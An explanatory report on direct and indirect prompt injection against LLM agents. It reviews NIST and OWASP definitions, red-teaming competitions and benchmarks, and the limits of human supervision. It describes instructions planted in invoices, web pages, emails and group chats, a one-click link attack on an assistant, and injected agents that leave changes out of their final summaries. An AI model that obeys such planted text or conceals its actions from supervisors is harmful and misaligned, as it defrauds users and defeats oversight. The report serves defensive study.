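# Direct and indirect prompt injection: why human supervision reduces one risk more than the other

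## What separates direct from indirect prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow instructions the software's developer or user did not authorise. In direct prompt injection, that text is entered where the user types. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places it in content the model reads while doing a task for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared file.

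Both forms matter more now that companies use language models as agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching a mailbox, filling in a form and sending a reply. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, notes in its guidance that when a model has tools, the consequence of an injection changes from bad text to exposed data or unauthorised actions. A common safeguard is a supervisor, the person who directs the agent and can watch, approve or stop its work (the "human in the loop"). How much a supervisor can do depends a good deal on the form of the attack, because of how applications pass text to a model.

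Practitioners rank prompt injection as the biggest risk to LLM applications, although public databases record relatively few incidents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published the third version of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row. OWASP also checked this vote against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten, as the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains; it stayed first because the vote carries three quarters of the weight. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams know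 this attack and work hard against it, so fewer clean cases reach the databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if many victims never noticed the attack, and we cannot tell from the databases which explanation is correct.

### One context for everything

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the application combines it with other material to form the context, which is all the text and images that the model processes at one time. The context usually begins with the system prompt, in which the developer describes what the application is for and how the model should behave. The user's message follows, along with the earlier turns of the conversation. Many applications also search a document store or the web before the model answers and copy the passages they find into the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the model has tools, the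 context includes a description of each tool and the results of any that the model has already used.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a financial assistant. The model's context opens with a line from the developer telling it to be helpful and concise. The user then asks about a company's net income in one quarter, the model answers, and the user asks about operating cash flow. The application adds documents from a database, including the company's results announcement. The user wrote the two questions and read the answer, but may never see the developer's line or the documents.

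An agent's context grows as it works. The model produces a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as open a page, send an email, or run a command. The software carries out the request and appends the result to the context. The model then processes the longer context and produces either another tool call or a final answer. The text it processes at each step therefore depends on what earlier tool calls returned, and a long task can bring in text from places that nobody chose in advance. Some of that text will be untrusted content, meaning anything an outsider could have written or altered.

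Nothing in this arrangement enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of these applications to the lack of separate channels for the two, which lets an attacker deliver an instruction through a channel meant for data. Applications do label the parts of a context, for instance by marking where a document begins and ends, and developers train models to rank instructions by source. These measures make the model less likely to follow an instruction in a document, but they cannot guarantee that it won't, because the model processes the labels, the instructions and the document together, and whether it follows the labels depends on its training.

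Databases once had a similar weakness, and its fix shows what an enforced boundary would look like. In SQL injection, a poorly written program pastes what a visitor types into a form into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can alter what the database does. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a gap in it and the visitor's text separately. The software that connects to the database then ensures that the text only fills the gap. This works whatever the visitor types, so nobody has to recognise a malicious entry.

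### How the two forms got their names

The database comparison also gave the attack its name. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was told to translate a text from English into French but instead followed an instruction inside the text. It did so even when he tried longer instructions that warned it about trickery. The next day, Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that developers were already building products on GPT-3 by appending whatever the customer typed to a fixed instruction of their own. Any such product had the same vulnerability. Willison also found that a customer could get such a translation service to print the developer's instructions, which the developer might have wanted to keep private.

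A public demonstration followed within days, with a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. People found they could write posts that replaced the bot's task with one of their own, and one such post got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

Willison at first hoped for something like the parameterised query, an interface that would take the developer's instruction and the untrusted text separately and treat them differently. A reader, Niel Thiart, told him that one GPT-3 model already accepted a separate "instruction" and "input". Injections placed in the input still worked, because the model did not keep the two separate internally. Later that week, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no idea how to beat this one reliably. By April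 2023 he had concluded that the two-input solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models. Vassilev and colleagues described the same lack of separate channels in 2025, although models had changed a great deal by then.

In all of these early cases, the person using the application also wrote the malicious text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, observed that earlier research had assumed this, and asked what would happen if someone else wrote the prompt. They described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves an instruction in a source that an application is likely to retrieve. Later, a user with no ill intent asks the application an ordinary question. The application fetches the source and copies it into the context, and the model follows the instruction. If the model has tools,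 it may use them on the attacker's behalf.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on test applications of their own. Bing's chat could run in a sidebar of Microsoft's browser and read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when they were invisible to the user. An attacker can also email instructions directly to any assistant that processes incoming mail, without waiting for someone to visit a page. Greshake and colleagues compared a model processing untrusted text to a computer running arbitrary code. They found that most familiar categories of computer crime carried over, including theft of private data, fraud, false summaries of documents, denial of service, and messages that spread from one mailbox to the next.

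These were qualitative demonstrations on the systems of early 2023. They showed that the attack was possible on products in public use but did not measure how often it succeeded. Estimating success rates on today's models requires separate evidence.

### What the standard definitions cover

NIST and OWASP both divide prompt injection into a direct and an indirect form, but they draw the lines differently.

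NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker can do. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In the direct form, the attacker is the primary user and has query access, which means they can send the model queries and receive its output. In the indirect form, the attacker has resource control, which means they can change documents, web pages or other material that the model takes in while it runs. They add that a third party carries out the indirect attack and that the primary user is often the victim.

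OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines prompt injection by its effect on the model. A direct injection occurs when a user's input directly alters the model's behaviour in unintended or unexpected ways, and an indirect injection occurs when input from an external source, such as a website or file, does so. The 2026 edition replaced that text. Infosecurity Magazine paraphrases the new definition as input, from a legitimate user or a malicious actor, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Invicti reports that the entry now also covers instructions carried by images, audio and video, and injections that an application stores in its memory, where they can affect later sessions.

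OWASP and NIST disagree most plainly about intent. OWASP's 2025 wording explicitly includes a user who triggers unexpected behaviour by accident, while NIST defines prompt injection as an attack, which requires an attacker. NIST's definition is more useful for judging supervision, because an attacker can choose to put the instruction where the supervisor is least likely to look. NIST is also stricter in requiring the attack to override a developer's instructions. Coaxing forbidden material out of a model that has no such instructions in its context is a "direct prompting attack" in NIST's vocabulary, but not a direct prompt injection. An appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including two from NIST, but going by Invicti's list, neither is the taxonomy that contains these definitions.

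The table sets out the typical case of each form.

| | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the instruction | The user | A third party who can write or alter something the model reads |
| Who suffers the harm | Mostly the developer or operator, and people whose data the application holds | Often the user, or the organisation the user works for |
| Which channel it uses | The field in which the user types | Web pages, emails, files, tool results |
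| Who can see it | The user, before sending it | The third party; the user only by opening the source, and then only if the instruction is visible there |

Some cases fit neither category well. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who trick people into pasting text that contains an instruction they have not read. A third party wrote the instruction, but the user enters it. NIST's definitions don't cover this case, because the attacker is not the primary user and controls no resource that the model retrieves. Classified by channel, it is a direct injection, and channel is the better criterion for questions about supervision because the user has the text in front of them before sending it. A careful user could read it, or at least notice that it is longer than expected.

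### Jailbreaking is a different problem

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, and standards bodies have encouraged this. An older OWASP entry, *LLM01*, listed jailbreaking as another name for direct prompt injection. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for example by producing material its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a direct prompting attack with that aim.

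A jailbreak gets around restrictions that the model's developer or the service's operator has placed on everyone, while a prompt injection makes the model act against the wishes of the people it is working for at that moment. The action an injection causes may be harmless in other circumstances. No safety rule forbids forwarding an email or updating an address, for example, but doing so is wrong when the person who asked for it had no right to. A model that refuses every dangerous request could therefore still be easy to hijack, because the attacker's request need not look dangerous.

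In practice, prompt injection and jailbreaking techniques overlap. Vassilev and colleagues note that someone planting an instruction in a document can use jailbreaking methods to displace the developer's instructions. Partly for such reasons, the distinction is still disputed. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announces a second version of the company's taxonomy of AI risks, which merges the two categories that the first version kept separate. Merging them may make sense for a team that catalogues techniques, but it is less helpful for thinking about supervisors. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot knows what they asked it to do and has not been deceived, so asking them to supervise the result would achieve little.

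### The clerk and the invoice

In a hypothetical accounts department, a clerk supervises an agent that processes supplier invoices. The agent can open the department's mailbox, read attachments, edit supplier records and schedule payments. The developer has instructed it to match each invoice to an order, prepare the payment, and not change a supplier's bank details unless a manager has confirmed the change.

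Now suppose the clerk types "change this supplier's bank details" and gives a new account number. If a manager has confirmed the change, this is ordinary work. If no manager has, and the clerk's message still gets the agent to set the rule aside, it is a direct prompt injection. The clerk might be dishonest, or might be passing on, in good faith, a request from a caller who pretended to be the supplier. Either way, the clerk knows about the request because they typed it.

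Suppose instead that the clerk types only "process today's invoices". The agent opens each attachment, and the software copies its text into the context. One invoice contains the request to change the supplier's bank details to the attacker's account. If the agent complies, the next payment meant for that supplier goes to the attacker. This is an indirect prompt injection, and there was nothing wrong with the clerk's own instruction.

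The request can have the same wording in direct and indirect injection, and within the context it differs only in its position and the labels around it. The department can't have the agent ignore what an invoice contains, because the agent's job is to take the amount, the due date and the supplier's account number from documents that outsiders wrote. Suppliers sometimes change banks, and an invoice is a natural place to announce it. A sentence stating that the supplier has a new account is phrased as information, but an agent that is supposed to keep the records correct might act on it as it would on a command.

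There are four points at which the clerk, or any supervisor, could see something wrong or put a stop to it.

The typed request is the earliest point at which a person can catch an injection. If the clerk types the change of bank details, the clerk can see and delete it before the agent does anything. If the change comes from an invoice instead, the clerk has typed only "process today's invoices", and checking that request would not reveal the change.

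The model then reads the content, in this case the invoices. This is the only point at which the embedded instruction itself can be inspected. The clerk could open the same attachments, but checking every invoice would use up much of the time the agent saves, and the clerk may not see the same text the model receives.

The proposed action is the tool call before the software runs it. Some applications pause here and show an approval prompt, where the supervisor can allow or refuse the call. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends human approval for high-risk actions such as sending email outside the organisation or changing access permissions. Other applications don't pause. Vassilev and colleagues describe systems that turn a model's output into a command and execute it with no human supervision. If the application does pause, the clerk might see the supplier's name, the new account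 number and a button. The prompt could look identical whether the injection is direct or indirect. A clerk who typed the request will recognise it, but one who only asked for the invoices to be processed has to work out why the agent has proposed editing a supplier record.

The final answer comes last, when the agent reports on its finished work. By then the record has changed, so the report can help the clerk discover and repair the damage but cannot prevent the edit. The same model also writes the report, with the attacker's instruction still in its context. Greshake and colleagues list false summaries among the things an injection can produce, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that the effects may be too subtle for the user to notice. The agent might therefore report, truthfully, that it has processed all of today's invoices, but leave out the new account number. If the department sends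 its payments overnight, the clerk has until the evening to discover the change some other way.

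## Why does supervision reduce the risk from instructions typed by a user?

Supervision reduces the risk of direct prompt injection mainly because a supervisor who types an instruction can read it before the agent acts on it. This isn't sufficient by itself, because a person can read a harmful instruction and still send it, and the supervisor is not always the person typing.

### Four conditions for effective supervision

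A supervisor can prevent the harm from an instruction only if they see the instruction, recognise it as wrong, can act before the harm occurs, and have the power to stop it. For example, a clerk who spots a false account number the morning after a payment has left has recognised the problem too late to keep the money.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, gave a more general account of when a person overseeing an AI system reduces risk. In their view, the person needs causal power, the ability to take an action that would avert the risk. The person also needs epistemic access, enough knowledge to tell that the risk is imminent and which action would avert it. They need the self-control to choose that action and carry it through, and they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to avert the risk.

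Epistemic access includes both seeing an instruction and recognising it as wrong. A supervisor can have the text on screen without realising what it will do. Causal power includes both the ability to intervene and the time to do so. Sterz and colleagues give a malfunctioning stop button as an example of an option that only seems to exist, and even a working button can't help once the payment has gone through. Self-control matters most when someone has to watch a system for hours, as in their example of a person whose mind wanders while overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. A clerk needs much less self-control to reread a sentence they have just written.

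The four conditions for supervising an instruction don't include fitting intentions. They assume that the supervisor wants to prevent the harm, but in many direct injections the user wants to cause it. The argument is also conceptual and doesn't measure how often real supervisors meet the conditions.

Suppose the clerk in the invoice example types a request to change a supplier's bank details, and no manager has confirmed the change. The clerk sees the whole request because they wrote it. They can fairly easily recognise that it is wrong by comparing it with what they meant to ask and with a rule they already know, and they don't need to know anything about prompt injection. The agent does nothing until they send the message, so they can take as long as they like to check it, and they can delete the draft without anyone's permission.

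Recognition is the weakest of the four. If a caller posing as the supplier has deceived the clerk, the text matches what the clerk means to ask, so rereading it won't reveal a problem. The department's rule about managers helps here because it brings in someone the caller has not spoken to. Time is also short after the clerk presses send, because an agent can edit a record within seconds. A clerk with second thoughts has to stop it very quickly or undo the change afterwards. The argument for supervising typed instructions is therefore strongest before the message goes out.

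### Restricting access and seeing the text

People who say that a supervisor protects an agent from direct injection often combine two different safeguards. Restricting access limits who can type to the agent, which keeps attackers out. Visibility lets someone read what users type and catch a harmful instruction. A password restricts access without showing anyone the messages, while a public chat that an employee reads live provides visibility but lets anyone type.

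Writing the risk as a product shows where each safeguard acts:

*chance of harm = chance that an attacker's text enters × chance that the model follows it × chance that nobody stops it in time*

Each chance in the product assumes that the step before it has already happened. Restricting access lowers the chance that the text enters, the developer's training lowers the chance that the model follows it, and visibility lowers the chance that nobody stops it. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in a thousand comes from an attacker, the model follows one in ten of those, and the supervisor misses half of the ones it follows. Then one message in 20,000 does harm. If no attacker can type to the agent, the risk from typed attacks is zero, no matter how often the model would follow them or the supervisor would miss them.

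When the supervisor is the only user, restricting access accounts for nearly all of the reduction in risk. If an honest clerk is the only person who can type to the invoice agent, nobody can attack it by typing, even if the clerk never rereads a message. NIST defines the attacker in a direct injection as the user, so one could happen only if the clerk attacked the department's own agent. Visibility addresses the remaining problems, such as slips, requests based on someone else's lie, and text the clerk has copied from elsewhere.

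Microsoft follows similar reasoning when it decides which flaws to pay for. Its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which rewards researchers who find vulnerabilities in the Copilot assistant, lists prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker among the submissions that typically earn nothing. Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems gives the top rating, Critical, to an injection that takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf without any interaction from the user. The rating drops to Important if the attack requires one or more clicks. These rules leave out some harm to operators. A user acting alone can still push a model past the limits its operator set, for instance to obtain a discount at the operator's expense.

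Some agents, such as OpenClaw, restrict who can message them by default. People can install OpenClaw on their own computers and instruct it through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, most of these channels send an unknown person a pairing code instead of processing their message, and the agent works only in group chats that its owner has approved. A few workplace channels accept messages from every member of the workspace by default. These settings are a good defence against typed attacks by strangers, but OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page warns that even an agent only its owner can message may read web pages, emails or documents that contain an attacker's instructions.

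The distinction matters when a company widens access to an agent. Suppose a team has used an agent safely for a year and then opens it to customers. If the team credits its own supervision for the safe year, it may expect the agent to remain safe. But if restricted access kept attackers out, that protection ends once customers can give the agent instructions.

### Pasted text and prefilled links

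The argument depends on users having written, or at least read, the instructions they enter. But people often paste text they have not read closely, such as a long email thread or an error log. An attacker's instruction inside that text still counts as direct injection. Although the user has the time and power to delete it, they fail to recognize it because they are no longer comparing the text with something they meant to write. If the pasted text is very long, they may not even see the instruction.

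An older parallel in web security is cross-site scripting, an attack in which malicious code runs in a victim's browser as though it belonged to a trusted website. Microsoft's severity scale for online services rates this attack Low when victims have to enter the malicious code themselves. That rating should not be applied directly to agents, because few people have a reason to paste code into a web form, while pasting an email into an assistant for a summary is ordinary work. OpenClaw lists pasted logs and code among untrusted content and advises users to treat pasted instructions as hostile by default.

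If the user attached the same email as a file, the attack would count as indirect, but the user would be about as likely to catch the instruction. Supervisors are more likely to catch an instruction if they have read the text before the model processes it, usually because they typed it.

A link can take away the user's chance to check a prompt before it runs. *Reprompt* (2026), by the security firm Varonis, reported that one click on a genuine Microsoft link was enough to start an attack in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The click ran a prompt that someone else had written, and the user did not have to interact with Copilot. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) adds that the researchers extracted the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack continued after the user closed the chat.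 Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

This was a direct injection because the prompt went in as if the user had entered it, but it resembles an indirect one because a third party wrote it and the user was the victim. Three of the four conditions failed. The user did not see the prompt before the model processed it, had no time to act, and could not stop the attack simply by closing the window. The fourth condition, recognition, was never tested. A link that only filled in the text box and waited for the user to press send would restore most of the protection, although some users would press send without reading.

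### Shared agents and stolen accounts

A growing number of agents take instructions from a whole group. One example, described by the security firm Tenable, is Claude Tag, an assistant for the chat service Slack that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anyone in a channel can give it a task, which can run for hours or days. In private messages it works through the sender's own account, while in a shared channel it is limited to the permissions attached to that channel.

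With such an agent, each member can use permissions that they may not hold personally. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. OpenClaw considers this fine for teammates who trust each other, but does not support sharing one agent between people who don't. Elsewhere, its documentation explains that giving each person a separate conversation history helps with privacy, but every member can still direct the agent to use the same permissions.

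An attack is direct when a member addresses the agent with an instruction that the team has not authorised, and indirect when the agent only reads that member's message while catching up on the channel. The difference is small enough that *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, also tests group-chat messages that tag the agent. Instructions placed in a group chat succeeded on every model in the benchmark, while instructions sent by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Because the group-chat result did not depend on the model, *LivePI* suggests that part of the cause is how the agent handles chat content.

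Everyone in the channel can see such a message, so the first condition appears to hold. But the agent can start work before any colleague has read it, which leaves no time to act. Even a colleague who reads it promptly may not recognize a problem, because they may not know whether the sender had permission to ask. In a channel of forty people, each may also assume that someone else is watching the agent.

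A stolen account leads to a direct attack, because the thief types in the owner's place. Restricted access is the first safeguard to fail, because OpenClaw trusts anyone logged in as an operator, which is reasonable until someone else has the login. Visibility then fails too, since the owner is not there to see what the thief types. The owner may later find the messages in the history and recognise them immediately, but by then the agent has acted.

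A thief logged in as the clerk may not need prompt injection. The thief can ask for a list of upcoming payments, which the agent should provide when the real clerk asks. The thief needs an injection only to do something the clerk may not do, such as changing bank details without a manager's confirmation. Better supervision of prompts would therefore be a poor defense against stolen accounts, and stronger login checks would address the cause.

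### When the user is the attacker

When a company puts a customer-service bot on its website, anyone can type to it, including people who want to cheat the company. A customer who tries to talk the bot into an undeserved refund is making a direct injection. All four conditions hold for this customer, who can see the instruction, knows it is wrong, has time to reconsider and could delete it. But the customer lacks what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

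The company's staff have the right intentions, but they usually don't see the message before the bot answers. They could read every conversation live and hold back suspicious requests, but then they would be doing much of the work the bot was meant to save them. Reviewing the logs each evening takes less work and may show which customers cheated, but it happens too late to stop the bot.

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of profit-seeking behaviour in customer service, isolates this situation by testing five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as agents with no retrieval, browsing or tools. An attacker's instructions can therefore come only from the customer's own message, and neither restricted access nor an honest user blocks them.

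The public bot is a clear case of direct injection under NIST's definition, so supervision doesn't always reduce the direct risk. It does when the supervisor controls who can type, or when someone other than the attacker reads the text before the model acts on it. Otherwise, the operator depends on the model to refuse and on any limits the surrounding software places on its actions.

### The 2025 red-teaming competition

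The largest early attempt to measure how often models refuse covered both direct and indirect prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public red-teaming competition, in which people were allowed to attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors that included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 language models.

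Zou and colleagues wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a rule for the participant to break. In one, a medical clerk agent could access the records of 100 patients but was told to retrieve only the current user's. The participant played that user and had to obtain someone else's records. In another, an agent sold insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and the participant had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. For indirect attacks, participants planted instructions in data the agent would read, such as log entries. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge decided whether an attack had worked, and human experts were available to hear appeals.

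The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. In this competition, the organisers measured it per user session, which can include several attempts. The table shows the averages as percentages.

| What the attacker obtained | Direct | Indirect | Both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 | 17.1 |
| An agent pursuing an unauthorised objective | 7.0 | No figure | 7.0 |
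| Prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| A prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 | 15.9 |
| All categories | 5.7 | 27.1 | 12.7 |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and nearly nine times as often when the aim was a prohibited action. No supervisor took part, and the participants typed the direct attacks themselves, so these results provide no evidence about whether a person would have stopped either kind of attack. In terms of the product above, the competition measured the chance that a model follows an attacker's text once it receives it. The comparison between the columns is also imperfect, since the two forms did not cover the same mix of objectives.

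A rate of 5.7% also does not make a public bot safe, because an attacker can try again. If each session had an independent 5.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty sessions. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker who learns from failures should do better. Participants broke every model on every target behaviour during the month. When Zou and colleagues replayed a selection of 4,700 successful attacks, most agents broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 queries.

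### What researchers have measured since

The models in that competition, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, are now several generations old, so its rates are best treated as historical. Gray Swan has since run a series of competitions on indirect injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

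The large drop from 27.1% in 2025 to those rates overstates the improvement. Dziemian and colleagues counted success per attempt, which gives lower figures than counting per session. In most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer, which the earlier competition did not require. They did not test direct attacks, so their results can't show whether the gap between direct and indirect injection has closed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a newer language model, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

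Other tests of indirect injection give higher figures. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, reports that the attack compromised the agent in an average of 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when an automated check applied fixed rules. Since two ways of judging the same benchmark differ by about four percentage points, small differences between separate studies probably mean very little.

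Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both forms on the same agents in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, which makes their study more useful for comparing the two. They built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and ran 1,878 direct and 1,998 indirect attack tasks. They sorted the tasks by who the attacker was, much as NIST does.

Direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones on seven of the eight agents. With GPT-5.5 as the model, OpenClaw followed 28.9% of direct attacks and 17.7% of indirect ones. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 59.6% and 41.7%. The difference was small for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (26.9% and 25.2%). The exception was an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, which followed 47.9% of direct attacks and 55.7% of indirect ones.

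Chen and colleagues chose attacks that had already worked on another agent, so these rates don't estimate how often an average attacker would succeed. When they stated the same malicious goals plainly, almost all of the agents refused. Some direct tasks also combined the user's message with instructions planted elsewhere, which may have raised the rates for direct injection. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models are generally better at resisting typed instructions. The gap in the 2025 competition may have reflected its models and scenarios more than any lasting difference between direct and indirect injection.

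Supervision can reduce the risk from typed instructions even if the model doesn't resist them, because the risk also depends on who can type and who reads the text first. An agent that follows 28.9% of skilled direct attacks may be quite safe from typed attacks if its only user is an honest clerk with a secure login. The same agent, with the same tools and permissions, would be an easy target on a public website.

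## Why does a supervisor not see instructions embedded in what the model reads?

Even if an honest clerk with a secure login is the only person who can type to the invoice agent, suppliers and strangers can still write text that it reads. To stop an instruction in an attachment or on a web page, the clerk must first see it and recognise it as wrong. These are the first two of the four conditions for effective supervision. Several obstacles make them hard to meet, and removing one often leaves the others in place.

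### Material that never appears on screen

A browser turns some of a web page's code into the page a person sees and leaves the rest undisplayed, including metadata such as descriptions written for search engines. An agent may receive both the displayed and undisplayed parts. *LoginTrap* (2026) lists several ways outside content enters a web agent's context, including the page's text, its underlying structure, the version prepared for accessibility software, and the page as displayed.

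*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes how a browser agent reads a page. When a user asks for a summary of product reviews, the agent calls a tool to convert the page's code into a shorter text version, then sends it to the model. The user may have the same page open in a browser window, but the model reads the converted text, which may not contain the same words the user sees.

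Other tools create similar gaps. If the invoice agent looks up a supplier in a database, the tool might return every field of the record, including free-text notes, while the clerk's screen shows only a name, address and account number. Many applications let the supervisor open a log of tool calls and their results, but Dziemian and colleagues, who ran Gray Swan's competition on indirect injection, argue that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

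Khodayari and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how much of the text websites address to AI models is visible to people. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from a public crawl of October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After reviewing 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 embedded instructions on 11,722 pages. About 70% of these instructions were in parts of a page that a browser never displays. Others were in the displayed part but still invisible to visitors, which brings the total invisible share to 87%.

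The researchers confirmed only 236 instructions as visible. Most of the others had disappeared from their pages by January 2026, when the researchers checked. Of the instructions they could still examine in displayable parts of a page, about 8% were visible.

Website operators had placed 78% of these instructions on their own sites, and most of the instructions were not attempts at theft. Thousands were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and thousands more to expose automated visitors. The largest group was meant to spoil the output of any model that read the page, and only 13 instructions were meant to obtain confidential data. Operators have an innocent reason to keep such instructions off the screen, because the text would confuse human visitors.

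The 87% therefore mainly describes the habits of website owners. The search could also detect only wording that resembled known injections, so it would have missed instructions disguised as ordinary text, which an attacker might well leave visible. It covered few pages behind a login and no private mailboxes, so the proportion may be quite different for emails and invoices. For public web pages, though, the figure suggests that a supervisor who sees nothing odd on a page has ruled out only a small share of the instructions it might contain.

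Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked by having 13 models summarise pages that contained 100 of the instructions, with each page in four forms. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, but in 1.1% when they received its code or a structured snapshot. Khodayari and colleagues explain that converting a page to plain text removes the clues that a passage was hidden, so the model is more likely to take it for part of the article. A supervisor who read the converted text would find the instruction there, but would have to read everything else as well.

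### More text than a person can read

Suppose an application showed the clerk everything the model received, and the clerk asked the agent to compare possible new suppliers. The agent reads 40 web pages of 2,000 words each, or 80,000 words in total, which is about the length of a novel. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Rounding this to 240 gives:

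*40 pages × 2,000 words ÷ 240 words a minute ≈ 333 minutes*

Checking everything would take about five and a half hours. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the time would range from roughly four and a half hours to a little over seven and a half. If the clerk could have done the research alone in three hours by skimming and closing irrelevant pages, delegating it and checking everything would take longer than not using the agent.

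The calculation underestimates the supervisor's task because it covers only the words on the page. The underlying code is usually much longer, and few clerks could read it at all. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, about a fifth of the runs that used page code and about a quarter of those that used the full server response ended in an error because the input was longer than some of the models could process.

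The clerk could read a random sample instead. If one of the 40 pages contains an instruction, reading four pages takes 33 minutes and has a 10% chance of including that page. Reading 20 pages raises the chance to 50% but takes almost three hours. Even if the sample includes that page, the clerk may not notice the instruction or realise what it would do.

A clerk who concentrates on suspicious websites can miss instructions on reputable ones, which also publish text written by outsiders. If the clerk trusts a page because of the company that runs it, they might be trusting text written by an anonymous seller. In the web survey, about a fifth of the instructions were in material that third parties had posted on someone else's platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings.

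Summaries take less time to read, but they separate the supervisor from the source. One agent might read the 40 pages and pass its notes to a second agent, which recommends a supplier. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) points out that a malicious page can affect other agents that use the first agent's summaries or extracted data. The clerk who supervises the second agent could read all of its input in a few minutes without seeing the page where the attack began.

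### Instructions that look like ordinary business

A clerk may read all of a document that contains an injected instruction without recognising it. A fraudulent invoice that announces a new bank account looks much like an honest notice of the same change, and an attacker who knows how suppliers write does not need to include anything that looks like a command to a machine.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that researchers are mistaken to treat prompt injection as a problem of instructions hidden in data. In one example, an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Nothing is wrong with the wording, so the agent should pay only if the department head really did approve the refund. An agent that ignored every such statement would be safe from false ones, but it would also fail to pay properly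 approved refunds.

They base this argument on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which it occurs. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes each norm by the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five elements to an agent's actions. The conditions then include what the user has authorised, which cannot be determined from the email alone.

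To test this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one email, the clause claimed an authority to act, such as a company policy that allowed the assistant to send confirmations, and in the other it made a neutral request. They then gave all 8,400 emails to two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's program for detecting prompt injections, and measured how well each version could tell the two kinds of email apart.

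The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier gives a higher risk score to a random email that claims authority than to a random neutral one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The newer version of Prompt Guard scored 0.59, so it ranked the neutral email as riskier about 41% of the time. The older version scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

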